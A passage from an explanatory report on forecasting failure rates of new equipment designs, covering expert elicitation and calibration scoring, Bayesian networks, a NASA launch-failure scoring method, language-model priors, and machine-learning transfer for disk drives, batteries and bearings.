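$$F(t) = 1 - 0.9^{(t/t_{10})^{\beta}}$$

Suppose two engineers agree that 10 percent of pumps of a new model will fail within four years. One expects scattered failures, with a Weibull shape of 1.5, and the other expects them close together, with a shape of 3. The corresponding scales are 17.9 and 8.5 years, so an analyst who asked only for the scale could wrongly conclude that the engineers disagreed about the early years. If the analyst combined the first engineer's scale with the second's shape, the forecast would be that only 1 percent of pumps fail within four years, although both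 engineers expect 10 percent.

We can get the shape by also asking the engineer for $t_{50}$, the age by which half the units fail, because $\beta = 1.88/\ln(t_{50}/t_{10})$. Answers of 4 years for $t_{10}$ and 12 years for $t_{50}$ imply a shape of 1.7 and a scale of 14.9 years, so the engineer only has to estimate ages and doesn't need to know what shape and scale mean.

A 2020 case study from the disk-drive industry took this approach for new products that had few or no failures in testing. The analysts rewrote the Weibull distribution so that technical experts could supply meaningful priors, and also used historical data. Their estimate of the shape depended heavily on whether they knew when the failures had occurred. This is expected because a count of failures at one age is compatible with any shape, as with the cracked steam-generator tubes.

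Experts can also estimate points on a failure curve when the cause of failure is a load instead of age. *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (Das, Guttromson and Catanach, 2024) models the probability that power-grid components fail under the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Few laboratory tests were available because they are expensive. Specialists therefore estimate the chance of failure at two voltages, with bounds on each estimate, and a computer search finds the prior parameters that best reproduce their answers.

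### Scoring the experts

Experts usually make their ranges too narrow, so more than one in ten true values fall outside ranges meant to have a 90 percent chance of containing them. Jenkins (2022), in *O&M cost modelling of large component major replacement*, a thesis on offshore wind turbines, describes two other common errors. People who start from a given figure adjust it too little, which is called anchoring. They also overestimate the likelihood of events that come easily to mind, such as a recent gearbox failure. Asking for the low end of the range first, then the high end, and the middle value last can reduce anchoring.

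Some procedures let experts correct one another. In the Sheffield method, experts give individual estimates and then agree on a joint one, while in the Delphi method they revise their estimates over several anonymous rounds. The Classical Model, which Jenkins used, keeps the experts apart and scores them. Each expert first answers calibration questions to which only the analyst knows the answers. For every question, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

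These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, the true values should fall into them in the proportions $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. If the observed proportions over $q$ questions are $s_i$, the accuracy score is

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 > 2q\sum_i s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. With ten questions, an expert who misses once and whose other answers split evenly around the median scores 0.68. Two misses at each end bring the score down to 0.10, and three at each end to 0.002.

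An expert could score well on accuracy by giving uselessly wide ranges, so a second score rewards narrow ones. The analyst takes a background range slightly wider than all the experts' answers to a question. If $r_i$ is the fraction of that range covered by interval $i$, the information score is

$$I = \sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

averaged over the questions. Suppose the background range is 0 to 0.20. An expert who answers 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 scores 0.61, and one who answers 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 scores 1.78. The second range is a quarter as wide, but the score is only about three times as high. If the narrower ranges led to six misses instead of one, the accuracy score would fall by a factor of nearly 400, so bluffing does not pay.

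The expert's weight is $C \times I$, or zero if $C$ is below a cutoff. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the calibration questions.

Jenkins cites a review of more than 300 experts in which 73 percent would have received zero weight at a cutoff of 0.05. Colson and Cooke compared the Classical Model with simple averaging in 33 studies and found that the Classical Model did better. But those comparisons used calibration questions, because the answers to the real questions rarely become known.

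### Six experts on a 15-megawatt turbine

Between April and June 2021, Jenkins interviewed six wind-energy experts about 15-megawatt offshore turbines, which then had no service record. The experts were asked how often the generator, gearbox and rotor (the blades and hub) would need to be replaced using a heavy-lift ship in each of four designs. The designs combined a fixed or floating foundation with either a direct-drive generator, which needs no gearbox, or a medium-speed gearbox and generator.

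The experts received a summary of the published evidence a week in advance. They then answered ten calibration questions about failures of onshore turbines and ten questions about the new designs. For most of the questions about the new designs, they were given a rate for turbines of 2 to 4 megawatts and estimated the percentage by which it would change. Those older turbines needed 0.154 gearbox, 0.095 generator and 0.001 blade replacements per turbine per year.

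The table gives the median forecast for each part, in replacements per turbine per year, with the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Part | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: direct-drive generator | 0.041 (0.019–0.063) | 0.021 (0.007–0.038) |
| Fixed: medium-speed generator | 0.032 (0.014–0.057) | 0.010 (0.002–0.026) |
| Fixed: gearbox | 0.063 (0.027–0.095) | 0.022 (0.008–0.035) |
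| Fixed: rotor, either drive | 0.009 (0.004–0.012) | 0.003 (0.001–0.007) |
| Floating: direct-drive generator | 0.048 (0.025–0.069) | 0.042 (0.016–0.060) |
| Floating: medium-speed generator | 0.038 (0.020–0.061) | 0.012 (0.004–0.030) |
| Floating: gearbox | 0.070 (0.038–0.101) | 0.034 (0.016–0.042) |
| Floating: rotor, either drive | 0.011 (0.005–0.015) | 0.003 (0.001–0.007) |

Performance weighting cut most medians by a half to three quarters. The exception was the direct-drive generator on a floating turbine, whose median fell by only an eighth. One expert received 81 percent of the weight, another 18 percent and a third 1 percent. The other three received none.

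For 100 fixed turbines with gearboxes, adding the medians gives about 10 major replacements a year with equal weights and 3.5 with performance weights, compared with 25 at the old turbines' rates. Both sets of weights give more replacements for floating turbines than for fixed ones, and more for turbines with gearboxes than for direct drive. But the increase for floating turbines is 14 to 18 percent with equal weights and 40 to 88 percent with performance weights.

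Jenkins preferred the performance weights and used them to model maintenance costs. They improved the combined forecast's score on the calibration questions from 0.02 to 0.063. But the cutoff that produced this result was only 0.00028, so an expert would have passed even if six of ten true answers fell outside their ranges, three above and three below. The calibration questions also covered all failures of onshore turbines, most of them small, which are quite different from the replacement of a 15-megawatt generator at sea.

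With only ten questions, luck also affects the scores. Two perfectly calibrated experts would get accuracy scores that differ by a factor of four or more about one time in six, so the test is weak grounds for giving one person 81 percent of the weight. The conference paper *Estimating the major replacement rates in next-generation offshore wind turbines* (Jenkins, Belton and colleagues, 2022) reports only the equal-weight results. Two quite different forecasts from the same six interviews are therefore in circulation, and a cautious owner would plan for both.

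The ranges may also hide disagreement among the experts, because Jenkins averaged their percentiles. If one expert says 0.01 to 0.03 and another says 0.05 to 0.09, the average is 0.03 to 0.06, which overlaps the first expert's range only at 0.03. Treating each expert as equally likely to be right would give a range of roughly 0.01 to 0.09.

The experts' reasons matter as much as their numbers. They expected fewer generator and gearbox replacements because the industry had learned from early failures and moved to newer designs. They expected more rotor replacements because longer blades have more room for defects and weather damage. Some also argued that the old replacement rates would ruin the business case for new wind farms. This gives the industry a reason to want reliable turbines, but it is only weak evidence that manufacturers will deliver them.

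The only check so far is indirect, because it uses current UK turbines, which are smaller. Their gearbox and generator replacement rates were within the performance-weighted ranges. But they had about 0.06 blade replacements per turbine per year, five times the top of the equal-weight range for a fixed turbine's rotor. Jenkins read these rates approximately from a chart, and many of the blade replacements were probably part of planned campaigns. Still, the experts may have kept their estimates too close to the 0.001 in the question.

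### Combining design quality with service history

Experts can also judge the causes of failure, such as the quality of a design team, and use a model to calculate the probabilities. One such model, a Bayesian network, is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows from cause to effect. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. When the analyst enters an observation, the network uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the other quantities.

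The best-known example for equipment is TRACS, the Transport Reliability Assessment and Calculation System. The UK Ministry of Defence has to choose between competing vehicle designs before it has much test data on any of them, and City University in London developed TRACS for this purpose between 1996 and 1999 (Centre for Software Reliability, *Reliability Data for Military Vehicle Systems*, 2004). The older approach combined track tests of prototypes with predictions that added up the failure rates of parts. Fenton and Neil (2007) write in *Managing Risk in the Modern World* that this was very expensive and generally gave poor predictions, because it could not include judgements about design and manufacturing.

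TRACS builds a network for each vehicle from templates that match its subsystems. Engineers enter whatever they know about the reliability of each subsystem, then answer a questionnaire about the manufacturer and its design and production processes. Revie shows a small part of the network, in which the quality of the design process affects the quality of the inspection documents. A buyer can't observe the quality of the design process directly but can read the inspection documents.

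Suppose a new gearbox will fail 0.2 times per 1,000 miles if the design process was good and 0.5 times if it was poor, and the buyer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it was good. The forecast is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32. A good process produces good inspection documents 90 percent of the time, and a poor one 30 percent of the time. If the documents turn out to be good, the chance that the process was good rises to

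$$\frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.3} = 0.82$$

and the forecast falls to 0.25. Service history enters in the same way. If the same gearbox has already run 5,000 miles in another vehicle with one failure, the probability of that record is 0.37 for a good design and 0.21 for a poor one. The chance of a good process rises to 0.89, and the forecast falls to 0.23. Poor documents and no history would have given 0.45. These figures are invented, and TRACS has many more quantities, but the calculation follows the same rule.

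The network treats the documents and the service record as separate evidence of one hidden cause. This is better than multiplying the old rate by one factor for documents and another for history, which could count the same good engineering twice. The result still depends on the values 0.2 and 0.5, which someone has to supply.

Neil, Fenton and colleagues (2001) argued in *Using Bayesian belief networks to predict the reliability of military vehicles* that evidence about design and processes improves early predictions. Fenton and Neil later wrote that TRACS was more accurate than the old approach and made track testing unnecessary, but they gave no comparison of its forecasts with trials. Fenton was chief executive and Neil chief technology officer of Agena, the company that built the system with the defence firm QinetiQ. For a different network, which predicts software defects at Philips,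 they reported 93 percent accuracy in a validation on 36 projects. That result is encouraging for the general method but is only weak evidence about forecasts for trucks.

Revie reports that the users of TRACS found it extremely useful, but that other parts of the ministry had not adapted it for their own equipment. One reason is that a network needs so many probabilities. If a quantity has five possible levels and two causes with five levels each, its table has 125 entries. A third such cause raises this to 625, and experts who fill in these tables one cell at a time contradict themselves. Fenton and Neil instead let the expert describe the whole table with a single weighted formula.

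Revie chose to ask for less. The Bayes linear method needs only averages, variances and covariances, and it adjusts the forecast for a quantity $X$ after an observation $D$ by

$$E_D(X) = E(X) + \frac{\text{Cov}(X,D)}{\text{Var}(D)}\,\bigl(D-E(D)\bigr)$$

Suppose a buyer expects a ship's generator to run 1,000 hours between failures, with a standard deviation of 300. The buyer expects a short harbour trial to give the same figure on average, but with a standard deviation of 400 because the trial adds its own noise. The covariance is then 300², or 90,000. If the trial gives 600 hours, the forecast becomes 1,000 + (90,000/160,000) × (600 − 1,000) = 775 hours, and its standard deviation falls to about 198. The buyer had to state only five numbers, but the method does not give a full probability distribution, so a planner who needs the chance of running out of spares has to assume one.

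Revie used the method on two live ministry projects, one of them a choice between three bidders. Both projects tested whether the method helped the decision-maker, not whether its forecasts were right.

### PREDICT and car parts

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and the car-parts maker Delphi Automotive Systems (unrelated to the Delphi method) developed a similar approach for new products. Called PREDICT (Performance and Reliability Evaluation with Diverse Information Combination and Tracking), it combines the knowledge of a company's designers with hard data, including the performance of similar products and tests of components (*PREDICT*, 1999).

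Los Alamos National Laboratory's *PREDICT* (Kerscher, Booker and colleagues, 2003) describes forecasts that begin with the first concept, when a change is still cheap. The first estimate has a wide range, and the team updates it as the design develops. The method requires a diagram of how the system's parts depend on one another. Revie points out that a manufacturer has such a diagram, while a buyer comparing bids may not.

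The developers also adapted their questions to the people answering them. The *Example of Elicitation Worksheet*, dated November 1999, asks a specialist about a new sensor element in a fuel system. A note at the top warns that the worksheet is not a template, because its questions follow the way one team of designers thinks about its component. Tailoring the questions makes the answers more meaningful but harder to compare with those of other teams.

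### A scoring method for rockets

Some engineers doubt that forecasts should start from part failure rates. Williams, Ross and Nieberding (2019), in *Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, reviewed 54 failures of rockets, spacecraft and other large systems for NASA. They attributed 87 percent of the root causes to human factors, such as skipped tests or poor systems engineering, and less than 9 percent to hardware failure.

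Their method turns this finding into a forecast. An evaluator with launch experience scores a programme from 0 to 1 on each of 12 causes, such as insufficient testing, poor management or poor communication between teams, and adds up the scores. Ross and Nieberding had already scored 21 past rocket failures in this way, from a set of 359 launches. If $k(s)$ of those failures scored no higher than the new programme's total $s$, the forecast is

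$$P = \frac{k(s)}{359}$$

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the Centaur G-Prime, an upper stage that flew on the US Air Force's Titan IV rocket from 1994 to 2003. It scored 4.20. Of the 21 past failures, 16 had scored no higher, so the forecast failure probability was 16/359, or 4.46 percent. The stage actually failed once in 15 attempts, or 6.67 percent, excluding a sixteenth flight that failed before the Centaur was due to operate. Williams and colleagues call this reasonable agreement.

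The test could hardly have turned out otherwise, because one failure in 15 is compatible with any true failure probability from about 0.2 to 32 percent, and the method can never give more than 21/359, or 5.85 percent. That maximum is the overall failure rate of the 359 launches, and it is closer to the observed 6.67 percent than the forecast was. The test therefore provides no evidence that the expert scoring improved the forecast.

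A more serious problem with the formula is that the evaluators scored only failures and treated every successful launch as a zero, although successful programmes also have poor communication and skipped tests. Five of the 21 failures scored above 4.20. If 10 of the 338 successes would also have scored that high, then 5 out of 15 such launches failed, or 33 percent. If 100 would have, the figure is 5 out of 105, or under 5 percent. We can't tell from the failure scores alone which figure is closer to the truth. Williams and colleagues accept that their result is a lower bound because of the missing scores, and note that scoring 338 successful flights would take considerable effort.

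Hindsight may also have affected the test. Titan IV had stopped flying long before the evaluators scored it, and they knew how its flights had ended. The 21 failures behind the formula included the Titan IV failure that the test was meant to predict. Removing it and the other Titan IV/Centaur flights changes the forecast only slightly, to 15/343 or 4.37 percent. The scores are the larger worry, because evaluators who know that a programme had one failure in 15 can hardly judge its management as if they did not know the outcome.

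The evaluators also scored the stage's early development, when NASA planned to launch it from the Space Shuttle. More than half of the 4.20 points came from three causes that they linked to disputes between the NASA centres in charge of Centaur and of the Shuttle. Ross and Nieberding, former executives of the Centaur centre, put most of the blame on the Shuttle centre. By the time the stage flew on Titan IV, the Shuttle was no longer involved.

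The 1999 failure had a different cause. Someone entered a wrong value in the flight software, and the checks missed it. In the test, the evaluators had given software a score of zero and the actual failure 0.80. Williams and colleagues attribute the mismatch to organisational changes, since the Air Force had taken over the programme and Lockheed Martin had bought the manufacturer. That is plausible, and it means that a score assigned during design can be out of date by launch. The method may still help managers find weak spots, but as a source of probabilities it needs a test in which evaluators record their scores before the first flight.

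### Priors from language models

Expert interviews take weeks, and researchers have begun to ask whether large language models could do part of the work. For example, a person could state a belief in words and the model could turn it into a prior. *LLM-BI* (2025) tested this on a statistical model with three unknown parameters. The language model's priors led to almost the same posteriors as priors the researchers had set by hand. But the test used 100 data points, enough to overwhelm any difference between the priors, so the result may not carry over to an engine that has not yet run and has no data.

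In a coin-flip example in *LLM-Prior* (2025), the model turned a belief centred on one half, held with "quite" some confidence, into a beta distribution equivalent to 5 heads and 5 tails. After 8 heads in 10 flips, the most probable value moved from 0.50 to 0.67. The arithmetic is right, but the choice of prior is debatable because it leaves a 10 percent chance that the true value is below 0.25 or above 0.75, which many people would not call quite confident. An engineer who is "quite confident" that a redesigned seal will work could mean ten tests' worth of evidence or a hundred, and the forecast depends on which. Asking the engineer for a range, as the Classical Model does, avoids having to guess.

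A language model can also act as the expert. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to propose priors from their own knowledge and reflect on their choices, then used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far each prior was from what the data showed. The models could suggest the correct direction of associations between variables. But their moderately informative priors were often too confident, as human experts usually are, and agreed poorly with the data. Claude and Gemini did better than ChatGPT, and newer models may do better still.

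None of these three tests involved equipment failures. A language model's training data probably includes a good deal about pumps and engines from published manuals and accident reports, so the model might give a useful first guess when an owner has no specialist to ask. The data is less likely to include what the maker's own engineers know, such as whether a supplier was replaced last year or how the new production line is running.

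Testing such a model on old equipment would repeat the Titan IV problem, since the accident report is probably in its training data. A fairer test would ask the model for ranges on failures that occurred after its training data end, and score them as the Classical Model scores people's ranges. The model could answer hundreds of calibration questions in an afternoon, compared with the ten that the wind-turbine experts answered, so its accuracy score would depend much less on luck.

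## Machine-learning models applied to unseen designs

Machine-learning models find patterns in the records of older equipment without engineers having to specify what causes failures. With millions of records, as for disk drives, they can find patterns that engineers would not have thought to look for. But a pattern may not hold for a design that was not in the records.

"Failure prediction" can mean two different tasks. In one, a buyer has only a description of the new model, such as its maker, size and year, and wants to know how many units will fail. In the other, units of the new model are already running, and software trained on older models reads their sensors and flags the ones about to fail. A good flagging system helps an operator decide which unit to replace this week, but it can't help a buyer decide how many spares to order before delivery, because there are no sensor readings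 yet.

### Forecasting from the design description

Amer and Long also tested machine learning on the buyer's task in their study of Backblaze's disk drives. They used boosted trees, a method that adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. They scored the forecasts separately for drive models in the training data and for models that were new in the test year. The score measures how much probability a forecast gave to the failures that occurred. The table gives each method's shortfall from the best method in the same column, so lower is better.

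| Method | Shortfall, familiar drive models | Shortfall, new drive models | Failures forecast for new models (126 occurred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, tuned, with drive model and year | 1,341 | 480 | 795 |
| Boosted trees, simpler, with design attributes and age only | 2,542 | 120 | 247 |
| Regression with smooth curves | 1,388 | 60 | 251 |
| Hierarchical model, central forecast | 1,671 | 498 | 769 |
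| Hierarchical model, whole distribution | 124 | 0 | – |
| Last year's failure rate for the whole fleet | 4,798 | 48 | – |

The tuned trees forecast failures far better than last year's fleet-wide rate on familiar drive models but far worse on new ones, even though the fleet-wide rate ignores a drive's design. On the new models, they forecast more than six times as many failures as occurred. The simpler trees, which used only age, capacity, maker and year of introduction, also did worse than the fleet-wide rate on new models.

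Part of the problem is how decision trees handle values that were absent from the training data. A tree might separate a few drive models with high failure rates from all the others it was trained on. The software then groups a new drive model with the others, whatever their failure rate. Trees also can't extend a trend. If the largest drive in the training data held 16 terabytes, the tree treats a 24-terabyte drive like a 16-terabyte one.

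The hierarchical model's full predictive distribution scored best on new equipment models, partly because it was the only forecast in the table that accounted for its own uncertainty. The ranking of the other forecasts is weak evidence because it is based on 126 failures, 55 of them in 2020.

### Three ways to carry a model over

Software that flags failing units of a new product model has to apply what it learned from older models. Engineers help it do this in three main ways.

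One is to reweight the old examples until, taken together, they resemble the new model. If $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ are the shares of old and new units with characteristics $x$, each old example gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Suppose 20 percent of the old drives ran hot and 60 percent of the new ones do. Each hot old drive gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each cool one a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If 4 percent of hot drives and 1 percent of cool drives failed each year, weighting raises the forecast annual failure rate for the new drives from 1.6 to 2.8 percent. With dozens of sensor readings, engineers cannot count the shares directly, so they train a classifier to tell old records from new ones and calculate the weights from its predicted probabilities.

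Reweighting makes the old data less informative: in this example, 1,000 reweighted old drives provide only about as much information as 500 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also assumes that hot drives of the new model fail as often as hot drives of the old ones, which is doubtful if the design has changed. Jing, Yang and Guo (2026), in *HDFPM*, describe an extreme version by Gao and colleagues, who trained only on the disks most similar to the target disk, giving every other disk a weight of zero.

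Another way to predict failures in a new drive model is to find features that mean the same thing in every drive model. A raw error count may depend on how the manufacturer counts errors, while a sudden rise in the count may indicate a problem in any drive. Some methods train a neural network until a record's drive model can't be identified from the network's internal features. This can also remove differences that help predict failure. If the new drives log twice as many errors because they are less reliable, a method that makes old and new drives look alike will hide that difference.

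The last method is fine-tuning, in which engineers adjust a model trained on old equipment using a few cases from the new design. This is similar to partial pooling in a hierarchical model, since the old data provide a starting point and the new data shift the model from there. But fine-tuning a model to recognise failures requires some failures of the new design, while the other two methods can work without any.

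### Disk drives and their warning signs

Most disk drives report on their own condition through SMART (Self-Monitoring, Analysis and Reporting Technology). Backblaze watches five of the SMART readings, including the number of damaged sectors a drive has replaced and the number of errors it could not correct. Amer and Long counted a drive as warned once any of the five was above zero. Warned drives failed at a rate of 16.3 percent a year and the others at 0.40 percent. Part of this forty-fold difference arises because Backblaze removes drives on the basis of these readings and counts the removals as failures. A model trained on the data therefore learns to predict Backblaze's replacement decisions as well as actual breakdowns.

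Boosted trees using the full SMART record were good at ranking individual drives. The tenth of the fleet they rated most at risk had 47 percent of the next year's failures, compared with 19 percent for the hierarchical model, which used only each drive's model and age. The trees were worse at forecasting total failures, predicting 2.3 times the actual number in 2018 and 0.8 times in 2019.

These tests mostly concerned drive models that were already in the training data. Researchers have been trying to adapt such software to unfamiliar drives for about a decade. IBM researchers presented a method for transferring a predictor between disk models at a 2016 conference, according to Efficient Ops' *Can AI Predict Disk Failures?*. *Mechanisms for Integrated Feature Normalization and Remaining Useful Life Estimation Using LSTMs* (2018) describes a neural network trained on one Seagate model and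 tested on another. In predicting failures within ten days, the network had an average precision of 0.84 (the share of its alarms that were right) and a recall of 0.72 (the share of failures it caught). The paper calls the results for the second Seagate model "acceptable", which is too vague to compare with those scores. It concludes that a network trained on one model can work for a manufacturer's other models, but a single pair of models is weak evidence for that.

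*Robust Data Preprocessing for Machine-Learning-Based Disk Failure Prediction in Cloud Production Environments* (2019) reports that, at a cloud company, 43.9 percent of the failed disks of one model and 78.2 percent of those of another had zeros on all four of the SMART readings most closely related to failure. A rule that flagged every disk with any of these readings above zero could therefore catch at most 56 percent of failures in the first model and 22 percent in the second. An operator who had tested the rule only on the first model would expect it to catch more than twice the share of failures that it could catch in the second.

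The readings also differ between makers. Seagate made 99 percent of the Backblaze drives that ever showed a value above zero for reported uncorrectable errors or command timeouts. Only 11 of 129,893 Toshiba drives ever had a reported uncorrectable error on record. Software trained on Seagate drives would learn to use the uncorrectable-error count, but on Toshiba drives that count would almost always be zero. A zero looks like good health, though it may mean only that the drive doesn't report such errors. Readings can even differ within one model depending on how its name is listed. Of 624 drives of one 16-terabyte model listed without the prefix "WDC", 25 had command timeouts on record, compared with none of the 26,685 listed with the prefix.

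Using only the readings that all makers report is a remedy that misses few additional failures. With three readings instead of five, 72 percent of Backblaze's failures came after a warning, compared with 76 percent. But the remedy can't help with failures that give no warning, which were more common for some makers than others. Even with all five readings, a warning preceded 80 percent of Seagate failures, 64 percent of Toshiba failures and 41 percent of failures among the small number of Western Digital drives.

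Recent work has focused on mixed fleets. Jing and colleagues combined Backblaze's records from early 2023 with records from a Chinese storage company. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Their method scored 0.95 on two Seagate models and up to 0.88 in predicting next-day failures across a range of Seagate models. It did better when the models shared more SMART attributes, which fits the differences between makers in Backblaze's data.

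These scores may not carry over to a working fleet. Backblaze's drives failed at about 1.6 percent a year, so a fleet of 100,000 would have four or five failures a day. An F1 score of 0.88 requires at least 78 percent of alarms to be right, so this fleet could have only about one false alarm a day. Jing and colleagues report a false-alarm rate below 1 percent for the two Seagate models, but if 1 percent of healthy drives set off a false alarm each day, the fleet would have about 1,000 a day. Either their method has an extremely low false-alarm rate, or failures were much more common in the test data than they are in a real fleet. To judge whether the method is practical, an owner would need to know how many alarms to expect each day.

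Akewar, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *SMARTTalk* that existing failure predictors for solid-state drives need retraining whenever the hardware, firmware or workload changes. Their system turns short stretches of SMART readings into phrases such as "stable low" or "sharp spike" and gives them to a language model, which judges the drive's health. It was about 25 percent more accurate than the average of the existing methods. When a pattern is unlike any in its library, the system stores it and groups it with similar ones, without retraining. This is a promising way to handle new failure modes, but a new pattern is not necessarily dangerous, and only later failures can show which ones are. The tests used two of the six drive models in Alibaba's data, chosen partly because they had few missing readings, so a new drive model with patchier data would be a harder test.

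### New battery cells

Battery makers face the same problem, and a full life test can take months or years. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, tried to predict the life of new cells from public data on old ones. They trained their model on small cylindrical cells with capacities of 1.1 to 3.5 ampere-hours and tested it on 123 flat pouch cells of 73 to 84 ampere-hours, which also differed in materials and manufacture. They defined a cell's life as the number of charging cycles before its capacity falls to 90 percent of its initial value. The test cells lasted from about 250 to 1,700 cycles.

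The method has three parts:

- The "Learner" chooses which new cells to build and run for 50 cycles.
- The "Interpreter" fits a physical model of a battery to those 50 cycles and estimates 14 properties, such as how fast lithium moves through the electrodes. Their starting values and their changes over the 50 cycles make 28 features that mean the same thing in a small cell and a large one.
- The "Oracle", trained only on the old cells, predicts each new cell's life from these features. The Learner then uses the predictions to estimate the lives of the cells that nobody has run.

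Zhang and colleagues sorted the 123 cells by design and test conditions into 37 groups and forecast the average life of each group. The average error was 6.4 percent when they ran cells from every group for 50 cycles, and 7.2 percent when they ran only about half of the cells. They estimate that the second approach would take 33 days instead of 1,333 and use 95 percent less energy.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can transfer from old designs to new ones. The old cells mostly lost capacity at a steady or slowing pace, while most of the new ones lost it faster and faster towards the end, so extending the old curves would have failed. The method still needs data from 50 cycles on prototypes of the new design, which is far less than a full test but more than a buyer has before the first unit runs.

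For the 11 groups with no test data, the average error was 7.4 percent, almost the same as for the 26 tested groups, but the root mean square error was 2.5 times as large (142 cycles compared with 56). The forecasts for these groups used only the test conditions, such as temperature and charging speed, and no information about the cell itself. Zhang and colleagues generally took no more than 70 percent of the groups from any one cell type for testing, so most of the 11 were probably cell types already tested under other conditions. Some of the eight cell types also differed only in production batch. The result is therefore good evidence that the method can replace some tests, but weak evidence that it can forecast the life of a chemistry nobody has built.

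The study later appeared in *Nature*. Farasis Energy USA, a battery company, paid for it and supplied the new cells and their data, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days’ data* (2026). The natural next step is to test the tool on another company's cells.

### Pretrained forecasters

Since about 2023, researchers have trained general forecasting models on large collections of time series from many fields. These models can forecast a new series from its recent history without retraining, which is called zero-shot forecasting.

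Early results were mixed. *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025) compared six pretrained time-series models with two simple baselines, a linear model and a forecast that repeats the last cycle. In the shortest forecasts on one data set, the pretrained models' errors were 1.5 to 2.8 times those of the linear model. Newer models have done better. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) tested pretrained models on records of business processes such as hospital billing. Without retraining, most beat both a seasonal baseline and boosted trees, and the newest ones improved most. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of 97 tasks, each of three pretrained models beat every statistical and neural baseline listed.

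None of these three comparisons was about equipment failures. *PHMForge* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do industrial forecasting, comes closer. It tested six ways of predicting the remaining life of three lithium-ion cells from a NASA collection. A pretrained model used without retraining had an average error of 33.5 cycles. Fitting a straight line did better on average, at about 28 cycles, with errors of 5 to 7 cycles on two of the cells but 72 on the third, which sometimes regained capacity. The pretrained model's worst error was only 42 cycles, so a cautious owner might still prefer it. *PHMForge* found that fine-tuning a pretrained model on data for each target battery worked much better than either. With only three cells, all of these differences could easily change.

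El-Ghoussani, De Vita and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, used Chronos-2, a pretrained forecaster developed at Amazon, to turn readings from two types of Nokia equipment into features. They then trained a small network to predict from these features how many days remained before the next failure. The table compares the network's errors, in days, with those of the best conventional method for each device.

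| Device | Average error, with Chronos-2 | Average error, best conventional method | Root mean square error, with Chronos-2 | Root mean square error, best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 88 | 81 | 98 |
| B | 64 | 95 | 85 | 94 |

Chronos-2 cut the average error by half on device A and by a third on device B. The root mean square error, which gives more weight to large misses, fell by only 18 percent on device A and 10 percent on device B. Chronos-2 therefore helped most with forecasts that were already fairly close, while the large misses that cause unplanned breakdowns remained.

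El-Ghoussani and colleagues trained a separate network for each type of device and tested it on later readings from the same type, so the study doesn't show how the method would perform on a third type. They also excluded readings with no later repair on record from the training data, which would make forecasts for a more reliable successor too pessimistic.

Like older time-series models, pretrained forecasters need a history to extrapolate, which makes them less useful to a buyer of new equipment. Even after a few months without failures, a new engine type has only a row of zeros, which a forecaster would naturally continue with more zeros.

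### When the test data resemble the training data too closely

Published accuracy can be far too high if information from the test data gets into the training data, a problem called leakage. The best-documented example is in studies that diagnose bearing faults from vibrations. Researchers often cut one long recording into short pieces and put some in the training set and others in the test set. The software can then learn to recognise the individual bearing, whose fault is labelled in the training set, without learning which vibrations the fault causes.

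*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) examined 18 papers on bearing faults published in 2025. Eight split their data into training and test sets at random, nine by operating condition, such as load, and one did not explain its split. None kept all the data from each bearing in a single set. Seventeen of the 18 reported accuracy of at least 97 percent. In earlier studies, accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 40 and 60 percent when the test bearings were not in the training data.

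Holding some bearings back for testing, as those earlier studies did, also left fewer for training, which lowers accuracy by itself. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test data. In one simulation of 48 bearings, no method could be right more than 90.3 percent of the time on new bearings. A standard statistical classifier beat that limit when tested on bearings from its training data, which is possible only if it recognised individual bearings. A simpler decision tree scored lower on this test but higher on new bearings once it had at least four bearings to learn from. Leakage can therefore lead an engineer to choose the wrong method and expect too much of it.

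With real recordings from Paderborn University, random splits gave almost 100 percent accuracy. When Vieira and colleagues tested on new bearings, their best model scored about 80 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is a perfect ranking. Results on new bearings improved as the training data included more different bearings. Some data sets make a clean test difficult, including a widely used one from Case Western Reserve University. It has only one healthy setup, so dividing its healthy recordings always puts data from that setup in both the training and test sets, as *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) points out.

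Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce some of the good results that others had reported for Paderborn with apparently strict splits, including 98.3 percent accuracy from the team that created the data. So a strict split does not always lead to poor results, but the reasons for the disagreement are unclear.

Forecasts for a new design need a stricter test than predicting the failure of an unseen bearing, which has the same design as the bearings in the training data. The test has to exclude every unit of the new design from training and train only on records from before that design entered service. Testing at a new site likewise requires leaving that site out of the training data. *Towards Learned Predictability of Storage Systems* (2023) reports that disk-failure software predicted well at an unfamiliar data centre after training on several others. That is encouraging, but an unfamiliar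 data centre may use the same drive models as the others.

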